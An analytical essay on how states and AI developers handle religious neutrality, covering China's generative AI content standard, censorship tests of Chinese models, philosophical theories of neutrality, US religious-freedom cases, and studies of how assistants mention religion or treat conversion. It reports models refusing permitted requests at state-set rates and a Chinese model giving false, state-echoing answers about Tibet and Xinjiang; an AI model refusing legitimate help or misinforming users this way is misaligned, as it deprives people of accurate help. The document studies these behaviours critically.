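In August 2022, the UN human rights office published an assessment of Xinjiang based on official documents, satellite images and interviews with 40 people who had first-hand knowledge. The office concluded that China had arbitrarily detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a large scale, and that this may amount to crimes against humanity. It also found China's official definitions of extremism vague enough to cover ordinary religious practice.

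Beijing called the assessment the product of disinformation by anti-China forces. It says that the camps were vocational schools, that everyone in them had "graduated" by the end of 2019, and that the policy ended a series of terrorist attacks. Attacks did occur, and in 2014 assailants killed 31 people at Kunming railway station. They gave the government a reason to act, but they don't explain why a beard should count as evidence. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the assessment, without ruling on its evidence. Indonesia, Pakistan and Senegal voted with China.

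The dispute over Tibet is partly about who may choose religious leaders. The 2018 regulations require government approval for the reincarnation of a senior Tibetan lama. In 1995 the Dalai Lama recognised a six-year-old boy, Gedhun Choekyi Nyima, as the Panchen Lama, one of the highest figures in Tibetan Buddhism. Chinese authorities took the boy away within days and backed another candidate. UN experts have asked for independent access to him, but Beijing says he is an ordinary adult who wants privacy.

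Beijing bases its authority over reincarnations on a procedure that the Qing emperors introduced in 1793, while the present Dalai Lama says that only his own foundation may recognise his successor. The Qing precedent shows that the state has interfered in religion before, which doesn't support the white paper's claim that the state leaves religions' internal affairs alone.

### From regulation to model

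China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and require AI output to uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before release. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, counted 611 registered services by November 2025.

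The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, gives developers a method for the assessment. None of the 31 risks it lists is religion as such, but religious content can still fall under extremism, separatism, discrimination on the basis of beliefs, or a catch-all for anything that laws and administrative regulations prohibit. The catch-all appears to include the 2018 regulations' ban on publications that contravene religious independence from foreign control. A text urging Chinese Catholics to follow a bishop whom Beijing rejects could therefore count as a risk.

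| Stage | What the standard asks of developers |
|---|---|
| Choosing data | Reject any source if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| Filtering data | Filter everything, so that at least 96% of a manual sample and 98% of an automated one pass |
| Testing answers | Show that at least 90% of sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Testing refusals | Refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list and at most 5% of those on another |
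| After release | Monitor what users type, and suspend those who repeatedly enter prohibited content |

The list of questions that a model should answer must include at least 20 about China's beliefs. A model that refused to discuss them would risk failing, so its developer has a reason to train it to give acceptable answers.

The rule on sources may affect religion more than any test does. State media would easily stay under the 5% limit, but if a Tibetan exile group's website criticizes Beijing enough to exceed it, developers must drop the whole site, including its pages on prayer and mourning.

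Developers run these tests themselves, but officials also test models before release, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explanation of the 2024 draft. The standard is legally only a recommendation, but provincial regulators often expect higher scores than it sets, and one Chinese company advises developers to aim for a 97% refusal rate.

### What tests of Chinese models have found

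Researchers have mostly tested Chinese models on politics, and have covered religion mainly where it is also a political subject. The cross-faith benchmark that Baylor University helped create includes DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and ERNIE, but its questions are about topics such as grief and marriage rather than Chinese policy.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models refused far more often, gave shorter answers and made more errors. According to CEIAS, some refused more than 30% of the questions, while Western models refused at most 3%. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so differences in technology cannot fully explain it.

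Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found that Chinese-built models refused requests for help with peaceful political activity substantially more often when the requests concerned China. The researchers wrote 216 requests and changed only the city names and the word for the government to set the same request in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The models also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation supported the government.

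This experiment did not cover religion, but worship also involves people gathering. If the pattern carries over, a Chinese model would readily explain the doctrine of baptism but be more reluctant to help an unregistered church in Chengdu organise a baptism.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), an audit of refusals between July and September 2025, found that OpenAI's GPT-5, an American model, refused only 1.2% of requests overall. Religion in society was among the categories it refused most often, with topics such as religion and race or religion and the death penalty. DeepSeek most often refused sensitive topics about China, in both English and Chinese.

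Refusal rates don't capture answers that are fluent but false. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), a Chinese model asked about Tibetan Buddhism replied that Tibetans practise freely and that the situation is one of "harmony and stability", in language very close to the white paper's. The researchers scored the answer 15% for honesty and counted 11 false statements. They had selected questions that such models tend to answer falsely, so the example doesn't show how common such answers are. DeepSeek gave a similar answer when Hyperallergic asked about the destruction of mosques in Xinjiang (*"Who Is Ai Weiwei?" DeepSeek Refuses to Say*).

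### Open weights and hosted services

Some restrictions are in the model itself, and others come from software the developer runs around it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 model on 646 sensitive topics in Chinese through the company's paid interface. Some requests returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk", which suggests a filter outside the model. Users of DeepSeek's own app have also seen it begin an answer and then delete it.

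Downloading the model removes such filters but not the effects of training. *R1dacted* (2025) documents censorship in copies of R1 that researchers ran themselves. The censorship persists across languages and passes to smaller models trained on R1's output. But Chinese origin alone does not determine whether a model behaves this way. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the study's 10,030 prompts, mostly about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Developers abroad can also retrain a model to remove much of its censorship, as the American company Perplexity did with the version of R1 it released in 2025.

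Choosing an American model only partly avoids the problem, because Chinese state media also appears in the data that companies elsewhere train on, and it can make a model's answers more favourable to Chinese institutions. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that American models sometimes applied the political restrictions of countries such as China and Saudi Arabia to users who did not live there (reported in Fortune, 2026).

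### The conversion request

Official Chinese policy partly favours a user who is thinking of changing religion. The white paper expressly protects changing or giving up one's belief, so a public assistant in China could present having no religion as an equal choice, unlike one in Indonesia.

However, the approved options are narrower than the principle. The assistant could direct her to a registered Protestant church but not to the unregistered "house churches" that millions of Chinese Protestants attend. It could not encourage her to convert if she were under 18. If she belonged to the Communist Party, converting could lead to her losing her membership. If she wanted to join Falun Gong, the assistant would have to treat it as an illegal organisation.

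When a journalist for Christianity Today (2025) asked about house churches in January 2025, DeepSeek's answer included the advice that "avoiding publicity and organization is the key to avoiding legal risks". This is useful to a user in Henan, much as a warning about the Islamic courts is useful to a Malaysian. An assistant goes wrong if it presents the law as the measure of which religion is genuine, or gives the same advice to a user in Nairobi.

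Someone in Kenya who asks a Chinese model whether to leave Catholicism for a Pentecostal church will probably get an ordinary answer, since the known restrictions concern China. A developer who builds on such a model could check whether the answer changes when one of the two faiths is Tibetan Buddhism or Falun Gong.

### Licensing is not a strict form of neutrality

Kuru's typology classes China as an antireligious state, along with North Korea and Cuba, rather than a secular one. The label fits the Party's atheism better than the state's practice of supporting seminaries and insuring monks.

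The Chinese government describes its policy as equal treatment, with some justification as far as the five recognised religions are concerned. But a government that licenses religion has to decide what counts as a religion, who counts as clergy and which interpretations of doctrine are suitable. In China, making these decisions is official policy. French officials and American judges often make them too, as French officials did with the abaya, but their own principles count against it, and critics can use those principles in court.

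A Chinese congregation breaks the law if it meets without state approval. A defender could reply that every state sorts religions, as Norway does when it decides which communities to fund, but a Norwegian congregation that is too small to qualify can still meet without the grant.

A developer who wants a neutral assistant can tell it not to rank faiths, but applying the Chinese model everywhere would require a list of approved faiths and teachers for every country, and someone with the authority to write it.

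## Three meanings of neutrality: aim, effect and justification

An AI assistant that is told not to rank faiths could still either mention prayer to someone in mourning or leave it out. Developers who disagree about which it should do can all call their choice neutral, because the word has several meanings. A government or developer is neutral in aim if it does not intend to favour any view of life. It is neutral in effect if its conduct does not favour one, and neutral in justification if its reasons do not assume that one view is truer or better than another.

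Philosophers drew these distinctions for states. Richard Arneson, a critic of state neutrality, explains in *Liberal neutrality on the good* that its supporters see it as an extension of religious tolerance. They want government to stay out of disputes about what makes a life good, just as it stays out of disputes about which religion is true.

### Rawls, Kymlicka and Raz

The American philosopher John Rawls discussed neutrality of procedure, aim and effect in *Political Liberalism* (1993). A procedure is neutral if people can justify it without any moral values, or with only values such as impartiality and consistency. Rawls did not claim this for his own theory, because its principles of justice have moral content. He claimed neutrality of aim, which means that the state does nothing intended to promote one comprehensive doctrine (a general view of how to live, such as Catholicism) over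 another. Neutrality of effect is more demanding, because the state must do nothing that makes people more likely to adopt one doctrine than another unless it compensates for that influence. Rawls thought no state could achieve this.

Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, distinguished neutrality of consequences from neutrality of justification and held that liberals such as Rawls need only the second. Freedom of association, for example, lets a dull congregation lose members to a livelier one, and few liberals think the state owes the dull one compensation. Under neutrality of justification, liberals object only if the state defends a law by saying that one congregation's way of life is better.

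In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten distinguishes a policy's aim, the result it seeks, from its justification, the fundamental reason for seeking that result. A government that subsidises churches to raise attendance, because it believes churchgoers are healthier, violates neutrality of aim but not of justification. A government that builds hospitals for everyone because scripture commands it has a neutral aim but not a neutral justification.

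Joseph Raz, who thought that governments may promote good ways of life, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that neutrality can be a matter of degree. He also distinguished two ways a view of life can succeed, by gaining adherents or by becoming easier to live by.

### Should neutrality of effect go?

Rawls argued that any set of institutions influences which doctrines win followers, and that it is futile to try to counteract or even measure this influence. He admitted in a footnote that giving up neutrality of effect might produce an "excessively secular public life", and thought people might have to accept such results with regret.

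Rawls's premise is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, points out that even if exactly equal effects are impossible, effects can still matter, since a state could at least try to prevent or compensate for the worst of them. Tahzib borrows the philosopher Matthew Kramer's example of a state, Convivia, that makes Buddhism its official religion because this will promote civic peace. The policy is neutral in justification because the reason for it does not presuppose that Buddhism is true, yet having an official religion is one of the clearest ways for a state not to be neutral.

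A harder problem for neutrality of effect is choosing a baseline. If neutrality meant equal success for all religions, the state would have to seek as many Hindus as Christians, which nobody wants. If it meant keeping the present proportions, the state would be protecting the results of past favouritism. Tahzib does not choose a baseline, suggesting only that resources may be a better measure of advantage than satisfaction. Without a baseline, people can agree that a state should reduce unequal effects and still disagree about which effects are unequal.

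Rawls's practical argument is weaker for an AI developer than for a state. A developer can give two versions of an assistant to similar groups of users and ask which one helped them more. It cannot easily find out whether years of conversations with the assistant changed what people believe. If it found a drift towards unbelief, it could correct this only by steering users towards religion, which would break neutrality of aim. Developers should follow Rawls and not try to equalise the number of adherents, but Raz's distinction still allows them to compare how well an assistant helps a Sikh and an atheist to live by the views they already hold.

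### Neutrality of treatment

Alan Patten, a political theorist at Princeton, proposes a fourth sense of neutrality. A state is neutral in treatment if its policies accommodate rival views of life equally, whatever the results. He compares this to a philanthropist giving two worthy projects the same amount of money, rather than the sums that would make them equally successful. In another of his examples, a council opens a field to any team that signs up. Softball players benefit much more than cricketers, because too few people want to play cricket for a game, but the council has treated the two groups alike.

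Patten describes three ways to treat views equally, and each resembles an approach to secularism:

- Privatisation: the state applies general rules and otherwise neither helps nor hinders anyone's view of life. American separationists want this for religion.
- Generic entanglement: the state provides things that almost everyone values, such as a fire service that protects synagogues and offices alike. Missouri's playground grants were of this kind until the state left out the church preschool.
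- Evenhandedness: the state helps each view in a way that suits it. Norway does this when it funds Lutherans, Muslims and humanists.

All three can count as neutral in Patten's sense, so a secular state that funds every faith and one that funds none can agree about neutrality. They may disagree about cost or how public funding affects religion.

Patten bases neutrality on the value of giving people a fair opportunity to live by their own convictions. This gives the state a strong reason to be neutral, especially about religion, but other reasons can outweigh it. The state also owes no neutrality to a view that would deny other people the same opportunity. Maclure and Taylor's open secularism also treats neutrality as a means to other ends.

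Tahzib objects that this test can treat symbols as neutral when they are not. A crucifix in an Italian courtroom does not stop a Muslim from living as a Muslim, so it seems neutral if neutrality depends on opportunity. Patten later answered that citizens also need fair access to the state's symbols. Tahzib thinks this makes the standard too strict, since even a publicly funded Christmas tree would then restrict people's opportunities. This second objection seems too strong, because Patten could count the tree as a real but slight unfairness. He already says something similar about small subsidies for opera.

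### Sherbert and Smith

The US Supreme Court has used different ideas of neutrality in two cases about unemployment benefits. *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963) concerned Adell Sherbert, a Seventh-day Adventist whom a South Carolina mill dismissed for refusing to work on Saturdays, her sabbath. The state denied her benefits because she had turned down available work. The Court ruled for her by 7 to 2, holding that the state was making her choose between her religion and her income, and that only a compelling public interest could justify this burden.

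A drug rehabilitation organisation in Oregon dismissed two counsellors, Alfred Smith and Galen Black, for taking peyote at a Native American Church ceremony. Peyote is a hallucinogenic cactus that the church uses as a sacrament, and possessing it was a crime in Oregon. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the US Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the state could deny them unemployment benefits. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion held that a neutral law that applies to everyone does not violate the Free Exercise Clause just because it burdens a religious practice.

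In *Smith*, a law is neutral if it does not target religion, which is close to neutrality of aim. In *Sherbert*, the Court asked whether a law weighed heavily on a believer's practice and whether the state had a good enough reason for it. This test concerns effects, but it is narrower than the neutrality of effect that Rawls rejected, because the Court did not try to make religions equally successful.

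Critics of each approach say it fails to be neutral. Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting in *Sherbert*, objected that South Carolina would now have to pay people who refused Saturday work for religious reasons but not those who could not work then for other personal reasons. Scalia conceded in *Smith* that leaving exemptions to legislatures would put small religions at a disadvantage, but like Rawls he accepted the unequal effect, calling it an unavoidable result of democracy.

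Both tests are still in use. A 1993 statute restored a test like *Sherbert*'s, but since 1997 it has bound only the federal government, while *Smith* remains the main constitutional rule for the states. In November 2026, the Court heard a case that could narrow *Smith*. A Denver-area parish and the archdiocese say that Colorado violates their religious freedom by excluding their preschools from a state-funded program over a policy based on Catholic teaching about same-sex marriage (Free Speech Center, *Supreme Court hears challenge to Catholic preschools' exclusion from Colo.-funded program*, 2026). Scalia warned that granting exemptions under the broadest view of religious freedom would lead to "anarchy", and Ford (2026) writes in *Will the Supreme Court Forsake Antonin Scalia’s Warning?* that the conservative justices seem willing to risk it.

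The difference also matters for an AI assistant's general rules. A developer might tell a health assistant to discourage anyone from going all day without water. The rule doesn't mention religion, but during Ramadan it would affect mainly Muslims. A developer who reasoned as Scalia did could leave the rule alone, while one who reasoned as the *Sherbert* majority did would ask whether it had to be so broad. Under a narrower rule, the assistant could warn users with kidney disease or diabetes and help healthy users fast safely.

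### One hundred grieving users

Suppose that 100 people send the grief request. Sixty would welcome a mention of religious help and 40 would not. These numbers are invented, and the assistant cannot tell who is in which group. Its developer is choosing between three policies:

- Never mention religion.
- Always add a sentence saying that some mourners find help in prayer or a religious community.
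- Ask whether the user has a faith or tradition to draw on, and mention religious help only if the answer is yes.

| Policy | Users served as they wished | Neutral in aim and justification? | Neutral in effect? | Neutral in treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never mention | 40 | Yes, unless the developer wants to discourage religion or thinks it worthless | No, the 60 lose something useful | Only if the reply also omits secular views of death |
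| Always mention | 60 | Yes, unless the developer wants to promote religion or thinks it true | No, the 40 get something unwelcome | Only if secular sources of meaning get equal space |
| Ask first | Up to 100 | Yes, with the same exceptions | Nearly, if people answer | Yes, if each answer leads to equally good help |

All three policies can be neutral in aim and justification. Whichever one a developer chose, it could honestly say that it had no wish to influence anyone's religion and that its reasons assumed nothing about God. The developer therefore needs to consider neutrality of effect and treatment to choose between the policies, so Rawls's decision to set effects aside matters a good deal for an assistant.

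The figure of 100 for asking first assumes that everyone answers the question and nobody minds it. Suppose 15 of the 60 ignore the question and so hear nothing about religion, while 10 of the 40 dislike being asked. The policy then serves 45 + 30 = 75 people, still more than the others. Asking first would have to fail more than 40 of the 100 users before it served fewer people than always mentioning religion. The count leaves out the burden on users of disclosing their beliefs.

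The count treats all disappointments as equal, but they may not be. Never mentioning religion disappoints 60 people and always mentioning it disappoints 40, so silence does less harm only if an unwanted mention is more than 1.5 times (60/40) as bad as a missing one. For most people it probably isn't, since a mourner can skip an unwanted sentence but cannot use help that nobody mentioned. For someone who has escaped a controlling congregation, an unwanted mention may be much worse.

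The result also depends on the population. If only 20 of the 100 welcomed religious help, silence would serve 80 people and always mentioning religion would serve 20. A developer that chose whichever policy served more users would therefore adopt silence in one country and religious suggestions in another. This may serve most users well, but it isn't neutral towards the minority in either country. The result of asking first depends much less on which group is the majority.

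### Eight approximations for AI

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI model can be completely neutral about politics. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, a moderate position is still a position, and doing nothing tends to favour the stronger side. Outsiders cannot be sure of a developer's intentions or predict all the effects of an answer. Technical obstacles include biases in the training data and among the people who rate answers. A model that is balanced on average may also give one user a slanted reply.

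These arguments rule out perfect neutrality, but they do not show that all departures from it are equally bad. Fisher and colleagues agree, citing Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and offer eight ways to approximate it. The first four in the table apply to single answers, the next three to a whole system, and the last to all available systems together. They wrote about politics, so the comparison with secularism extends their work.

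| Approximation | What it involves | Nearest model of secularism | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | A strict reading of laïcité | French officials still answer questions about religion |
| Avoidance | Giving related information but no direct answer | The French or separationist reply to the grief request | Those replies do answer the question, though without religion |
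| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | American equal treatment; pluralistic teaching under European law | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Taking a side and labelling the answer as partial | Religious programmes on British television | A label does not give other faiths a hearing |
| Uniform neutrality | Answering alike whoever the user is | The general rules accepted in *Smith* | Users in different countries face different laws |
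| Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own outlook | India's separate family laws | Those laws apply to people whether or not they share the outlook |
| System transparency | Publishing a system's leanings | An openly established church | Citizens can change a church's status through Parliament |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many systems with different leanings | Competition among American denominations | A few companies make the most widely used assistants |

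Refusals are neutral only if the developer applies them evenly, for example by treating jokes about Muhammad and Jesus alike. China's standard also requires refusals, but officials decide which subjects are forbidden, so the refusals reflect the state's position.

Reasonable pluralism seems the best fit for the question of justice in the inheritance request. Fisher and colleagues warn that pluralist answers can become long, and can make a weak view look as credible as a strong one. A developer could also leave a reasonable view off its list, much as Indonesia's government presents several approved religions fairly enough but omits the option of having none.

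None of the eight matches principled distance. Reflective neutrality comes closest because it also allows different replies to different people, but it bases the differences on users' opinions, while Bhargava wants differences that reduce domination. An assistant that reflected its users' outlooks would agree with a brother who thought his sister should inherit less, and might agree with the sister if she thought otherwise. Principled distance would require it to tell both of them what she is entitled to.

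The approximations also depend on a prior decision about which questions are open. Fisher and colleagues tested several models, now superseded, on 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They wanted direct answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a range of views on 68.8% of the statements. The Declaration includes the freedom to change one's religion, which Malaysian officials and Indian anti-conversion laws restrict in practice. A model built to the researchers' standard would tell the user thinking of converting that she has a right to do so, instead of presenting that right as one opinion among several. This is a defensible choice, and it fits Patten's view that neutrality gives way where others would deny someone the same freedom, but some governments would not call it neutral.

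### One idea or several?

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, group neutrality with fairness as a concept whose measures conflict. They call a set of measures inconsistent if no model can satisfy all of them except in trivial cases. Researchers have proved this for three common measures of fairness, each of which a model could satisfy separately. Neutrality differs because, on Rawls's account, perfect neutrality of effect is unattainable even alone. Dai and Xiao's practical advice is still good: keep all the measures, since dropping one hides what the people who care about it value. For the 100 mourners, dropping the measure of effect would hide the difference between serving 40 and serving 75.

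They also compare "neutral" to "game", Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a word whose uses overlap without all sharing any one feature. Tahzib thinks neutrality is one concept with three dimensions, so a state can do well on one dimension and badly on another. The comparison to "game" describes the word better, because no single feature belongs to every kind of neutrality. A state could be neutral in effect by accident, for example, while its officials acted from sectarian reasons.

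French republicans, American separationists, Bhargava and Modood still all deny that a state may give a religion advantages because its doctrines are true, but they disagree about what else to require. The views called "secular neutrality" therefore share only a limit on the reasons for a policy. That limit rules out an assistant that recommends prayer because God answers it, and one that omits prayer because God does not exist, but it does not decide among the three policies for the mourners. A developer that calls its assistant neutral tells users little unless it specifies whether it means its intentions, its reasons, the help that different users get, or the way it treats them.

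## How AI assistants treat religion now

OpenAI and Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, each publish a long description of how they want their models to behave. Both documents give detailed guidance on contested questions but very little on religion. Researchers who tested models in 2026 found that they seldom mention religion unless the user does, but that when a user asks about converting, they encourage some conversions more than others.

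### Instructions from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in its Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Models should still approach questions objectively by default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A user or business can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one because it guesses that the user would like it. For example, a model should give a Jewish view of marriage if the user asks for one, but not just because the user sounds devout. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow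 the Spec.

Two additions are relevant to religion, though neither is specifically about it. One is a default to follow relevant social norms, which doesn't specify whose norms are relevant when a family in Lahore and a colleague in Lyon expect different things. The other covers how a model should use memories of earlier conversations. If a user who has asked about fasting in Ramadan later sends the grief request, her history is a reason to mention the mosque, though a French republican would object that the assistant was presuming her faith. If she sends the inheritance request, that history doesn't justify assuming that she thinks the rule is just.

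*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the new and old Specs "philosophically and practically similar", so the earlier wording is still a fair guide to the company's approach. The earlier Spec (OpenAI, 2025) told models to answer moral questions by setting out the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. The exception was fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, which models should plainly call wrong. Giving a daughter half a son's share of an inheritance is very different from those examples, so a model following the Spec would probably treat its fairness as an open question.

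OpenAI also told models to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, and to present "less mainstream" religious traditions with context and respect. But which traditions are mainstream depends on the place. Hinduism is a minority religion in Ohio and the majority religion in Gujarat, and a model that learned what is mainstream from American writing would explain Hindu customs to Hindus as if they were exotic.

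Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, because people in those roles serve others across deep moral and political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself, but speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Anthropic also hopes that people of many traditions and religions will have reason to welcome Claude. Mowshowitz describes the constitution as being about character and virtue, and OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of principles and rules for action.

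Civil servants in different countries follow different rules about religion, so comparing an assistant to a civil servant gives less guidance than it seems to. A French official would not ask the mourner about her faith, an Indonesian official could read it on her identity card, and an English council could direct her to the parish church. Indian judges often decide what a faith requires, while American judges try not to. A mediator is probably the best comparison for an assistant with users everywhere, because mediators represent no state and usually begin by asking people what matters to them.

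Each company's general rules on balance cover much of what it needs to say about religion, so a separate chapter would be needed only for what they miss. The conversion and inheritance requests raise disputed questions, which a model can answer even-handedly. But the grief request involves no dispute. The user wants help, and a rule about presenting both sides doesn't determine whether a model should include prayer among its suggestions.

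### The AllFaith benchmark

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, measured how often models mention religion in answers to questions like the grief request. They work mainly at four American universities with religious affiliations: Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). By omissive bias they mean a model's systematic failure to raise a perspective that would have been relevant. They built their AllFaith benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, in four steps:

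1. They extracted about 1.2 million possible questions from 837,989 real ChatGPT conversations, used AI models to reduce these to about 1,100, and chose 205 by hand. They then added 138 questions from religious and university contributors, which made 343. The questions are about matters such as forgiveness, infidelity and the purpose of life, and do not mention religion.
2. They asked 1,125 American adults to rate ten questions each, giving 11,250 ratings. Participants said on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes") whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders.
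3. They kept the 150 questions with the largest mismatch between people's expectations and the models' answers.
4. They put each question once to each of 27 models, with no other instructions. One of the 27, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also judged all the answers, including its own, and even a passing mention of religion earned full credit.

The models mentioned religion in about one answer in twelve (a mean score of 0.084). Models from American, French and Chinese companies all scored low, although Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's xAI, mentioned religion noticeably more than the rest. Across all 343 questions, the correlation between people's expectations and the models' behaviour was 0.257, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. People's expectations therefore account for only about 7% (0.257 squared) of the variation in how often models mentioned religion.

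Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in the 2025 Model Spec or in Claude's constitution. They do not call assistants' silence on religion hostility, and suspect that nobody decided on it. It may have emerged from training that favours therapeutic and procedural advice. They want developers to adopt an explicit policy.

### How much the 8% figure shows

Wingate and colleagues chose the questions based on the same gap they then measured, so the score of 0.084 does not estimate how often models mention religion in answers to moral and personal questions. If models had mentioned religion in a hypothetical 40% of their answers to the 193 discarded questions, the rate for all 343 would have been about 26%, three times the published figure. Only 32 or 33 people rated each question, so some questions probably made the final list because of chance variation in the ratings.

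An earlier filter also made a large gap more likely. The AI models that sorted the chat logs were told to keep a question only if a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. A French republican and a Baptist might disagree about which questions meet that test, so the filter builds one side's view into the benchmark before any model has answered.

The correlation avoids the first problem because it covers all 343 questions, but people rated most of them at around 3, or "maybe". When one of two measures barely varies, the correlation between them tends to be low even if they are related. A fairer test would include questions for which hardly anyone expects religion to come up, such as how to fix a bicycle, and check whether models mention religion less in answering them.

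The survey measured what people expect to hear from each other, not what they want from AI. It described the questions as "ethical, moral or religious" ones that might come up "between two ordinary people", and asked participants what they would expect an answer to contain. An atheist in Alabama may expect the neighbours to mention God but wish that they wouldn't. Even non-religious respondents gave moderate ratings. Wingate and colleagues take this as a sign that people of all kinds recognise religion as relevant, but it could also mean that non-religious Americans know what to expect from their compatriots. The average rating of "maybe" is also weaker than the claim in Baylor's announcement of the benchmark that most people expected religious perspectives.

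All the participants were American, and the supplementary questions came from a narrow group. Latter-day Saint materials supplied 26 of the final 150 questions, and Protestant, Jewish and Catholic contributors another 15. No Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist organisation contributed any, although Islam is the religion ChatGPT users ask about most. People surveyed in Denmark might well have expected less religion than the models offered, and people in Pakistan much more.

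The criteria for a mention are also unclear. The researchers describe meditation as a religious practice that earns full credit, but elsewhere they complain that models suggest meditation instead of prayer. One of their examples of silence is a GPT-5.4 answer that advises a user who regrets past mistakes to consider talking to a therapist, a counsellor or a "spiritual advisor", which the judge gave no credit. Another is an answer to "How old is the universe?" that gives 13.8 billion years. Most developers would be right not to change that answer, since the user asked for a number and can easily ask about creation too.

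The paper is also inconsistent about grief. Its results section lists grief among the topics on which models mentioned religion most, but its discussion section lists it among the topics on which they mentioned religion least. The paper's most interesting finding, that models treat religion as a subject for philosophy and neglect it as a help in daily life, should therefore be checked before anyone relies on it.

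These faults cast more doubt on the size of the gap than on whether it exists. Twenty-seven models from ten companies answered 150 serious personal questions, and nearly all of the answers left religion out, even though mentioning it in one word would have earned full credit. An assistant that receives the grief request with no instructions will probably talk about sleep, friends and counselling, much as a French town hall's assistant would.

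### Conversion in both directions

The same consortium tested the conversion request almost directly in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026). A simulated user who has belonged to one religion for life feels drawn to another and asks for the model's thoughts. The researchers tried every ordered pair of 14 affiliations, including atheism and agnosticism, so that a move from Sikhism to Catholicism could be compared with the reverse. They put the resulting 182 conversions to 20 models, for 3,640 answers in total.

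GPT 5.4, one of the 20 models, also rated all the answers, including its own, from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it), with 4 as neutral. Six people rated a sample of 28 answers, and GPT 5.4 was within one point of their consensus 88% of the time. Each religion's score is the average rating for joining it minus the average rating for leaving it. If answers averaged 5 on joining a religion and 3 on leaving it, its score would be +2, and a religion that the models treated evenly would score 0.

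All 20 models were uneven to some degree, and the pattern held when the question was reworded. Their averages were as follows.

| Affiliation | Joining | Leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic | Nearly all models encouraging | Neutral overall |
| Bahá'í, Sikh | Encouraged more than leaving | Encouraged less than joining |
| Buddhist, Hindu, Jewish, Sunni, Shia | About the same as leaving | About the same as joining |
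| Atheist, agnostic | Encouraged | Encouraged more than joining |
| Jehovah's Witness | Discouraged | Encouraged |

The odds that a model would encourage someone to leave their religion or atheism were 58% higher for a Jehovah's Witness than for a Catholic, and 103% higher for an atheist than for a Catholic. Individual models differed considerably from these averages. Buddhism looks evenly treated on average only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it while GPT 5.4, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek Chat v3.1 and Qwen 3.6 Max disfavoured it. Claude models tended to discourage conversions of any kind, while the other models tended to encourage them.

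The leanings showed mostly in tone. Gemini called a move from Hinduism to the Bahá'í Faith "a harmonious spiritual evolution". Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a Catholic drawn to Buddhism that many people romanticise it, and asked whether the user had explored Catholic contemplative traditions properly first. Llama 4 Maverick advised a Catholic drifting towards agnosticism to work through the doubts with prayer and scripture, which rather assumes that the doubts should be resolved in favour of faith.

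Israelsen and colleagues take no position on whether a model should challenge or support people who want to convert, and they decline to call the differences bias. Religions differ in how readily they accept newcomers, how much they demand and how far they tolerate other beliefs. A model describes Judaism accurately when it warns that conversion is long and that rabbis may at first discourage it. The researchers think post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour, explains much of the variation between models, because training data alone seems unlikely to produce such different patterns.

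Their caution is sensible, and it applies to good scores as well as bad ones. A careful assistant would warn a Malaysian Muslim who wanted to leave Islam about the Islamic courts before she told anyone. The judge might well mark that warning as discouragement, which would make Islam's score uneven. So the even score for Sunni and Shia Islam could mean that models are fair to Muslims, or that they seldom mention a serious danger. The study doesn't show which is true. The simulated user also never named a country, which makes such warnings less likely.

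Jehovah's Witnesses are a similar case. When a simulated Jewish user was drawn to them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned of failed prophecies and of the psychological harm that former members report. The Witnesses' treatment of people who leave is publicly documented, and Norway has withdrawn grants over it. A warning about that treatment is useful to someone about to join, but it is unfair if the model doesn't give the same warning about other communities that cut off former members. A developer could check this by applying one list of concerns (shunning, pressure over money, control of marriage) to all 14 affiliations.

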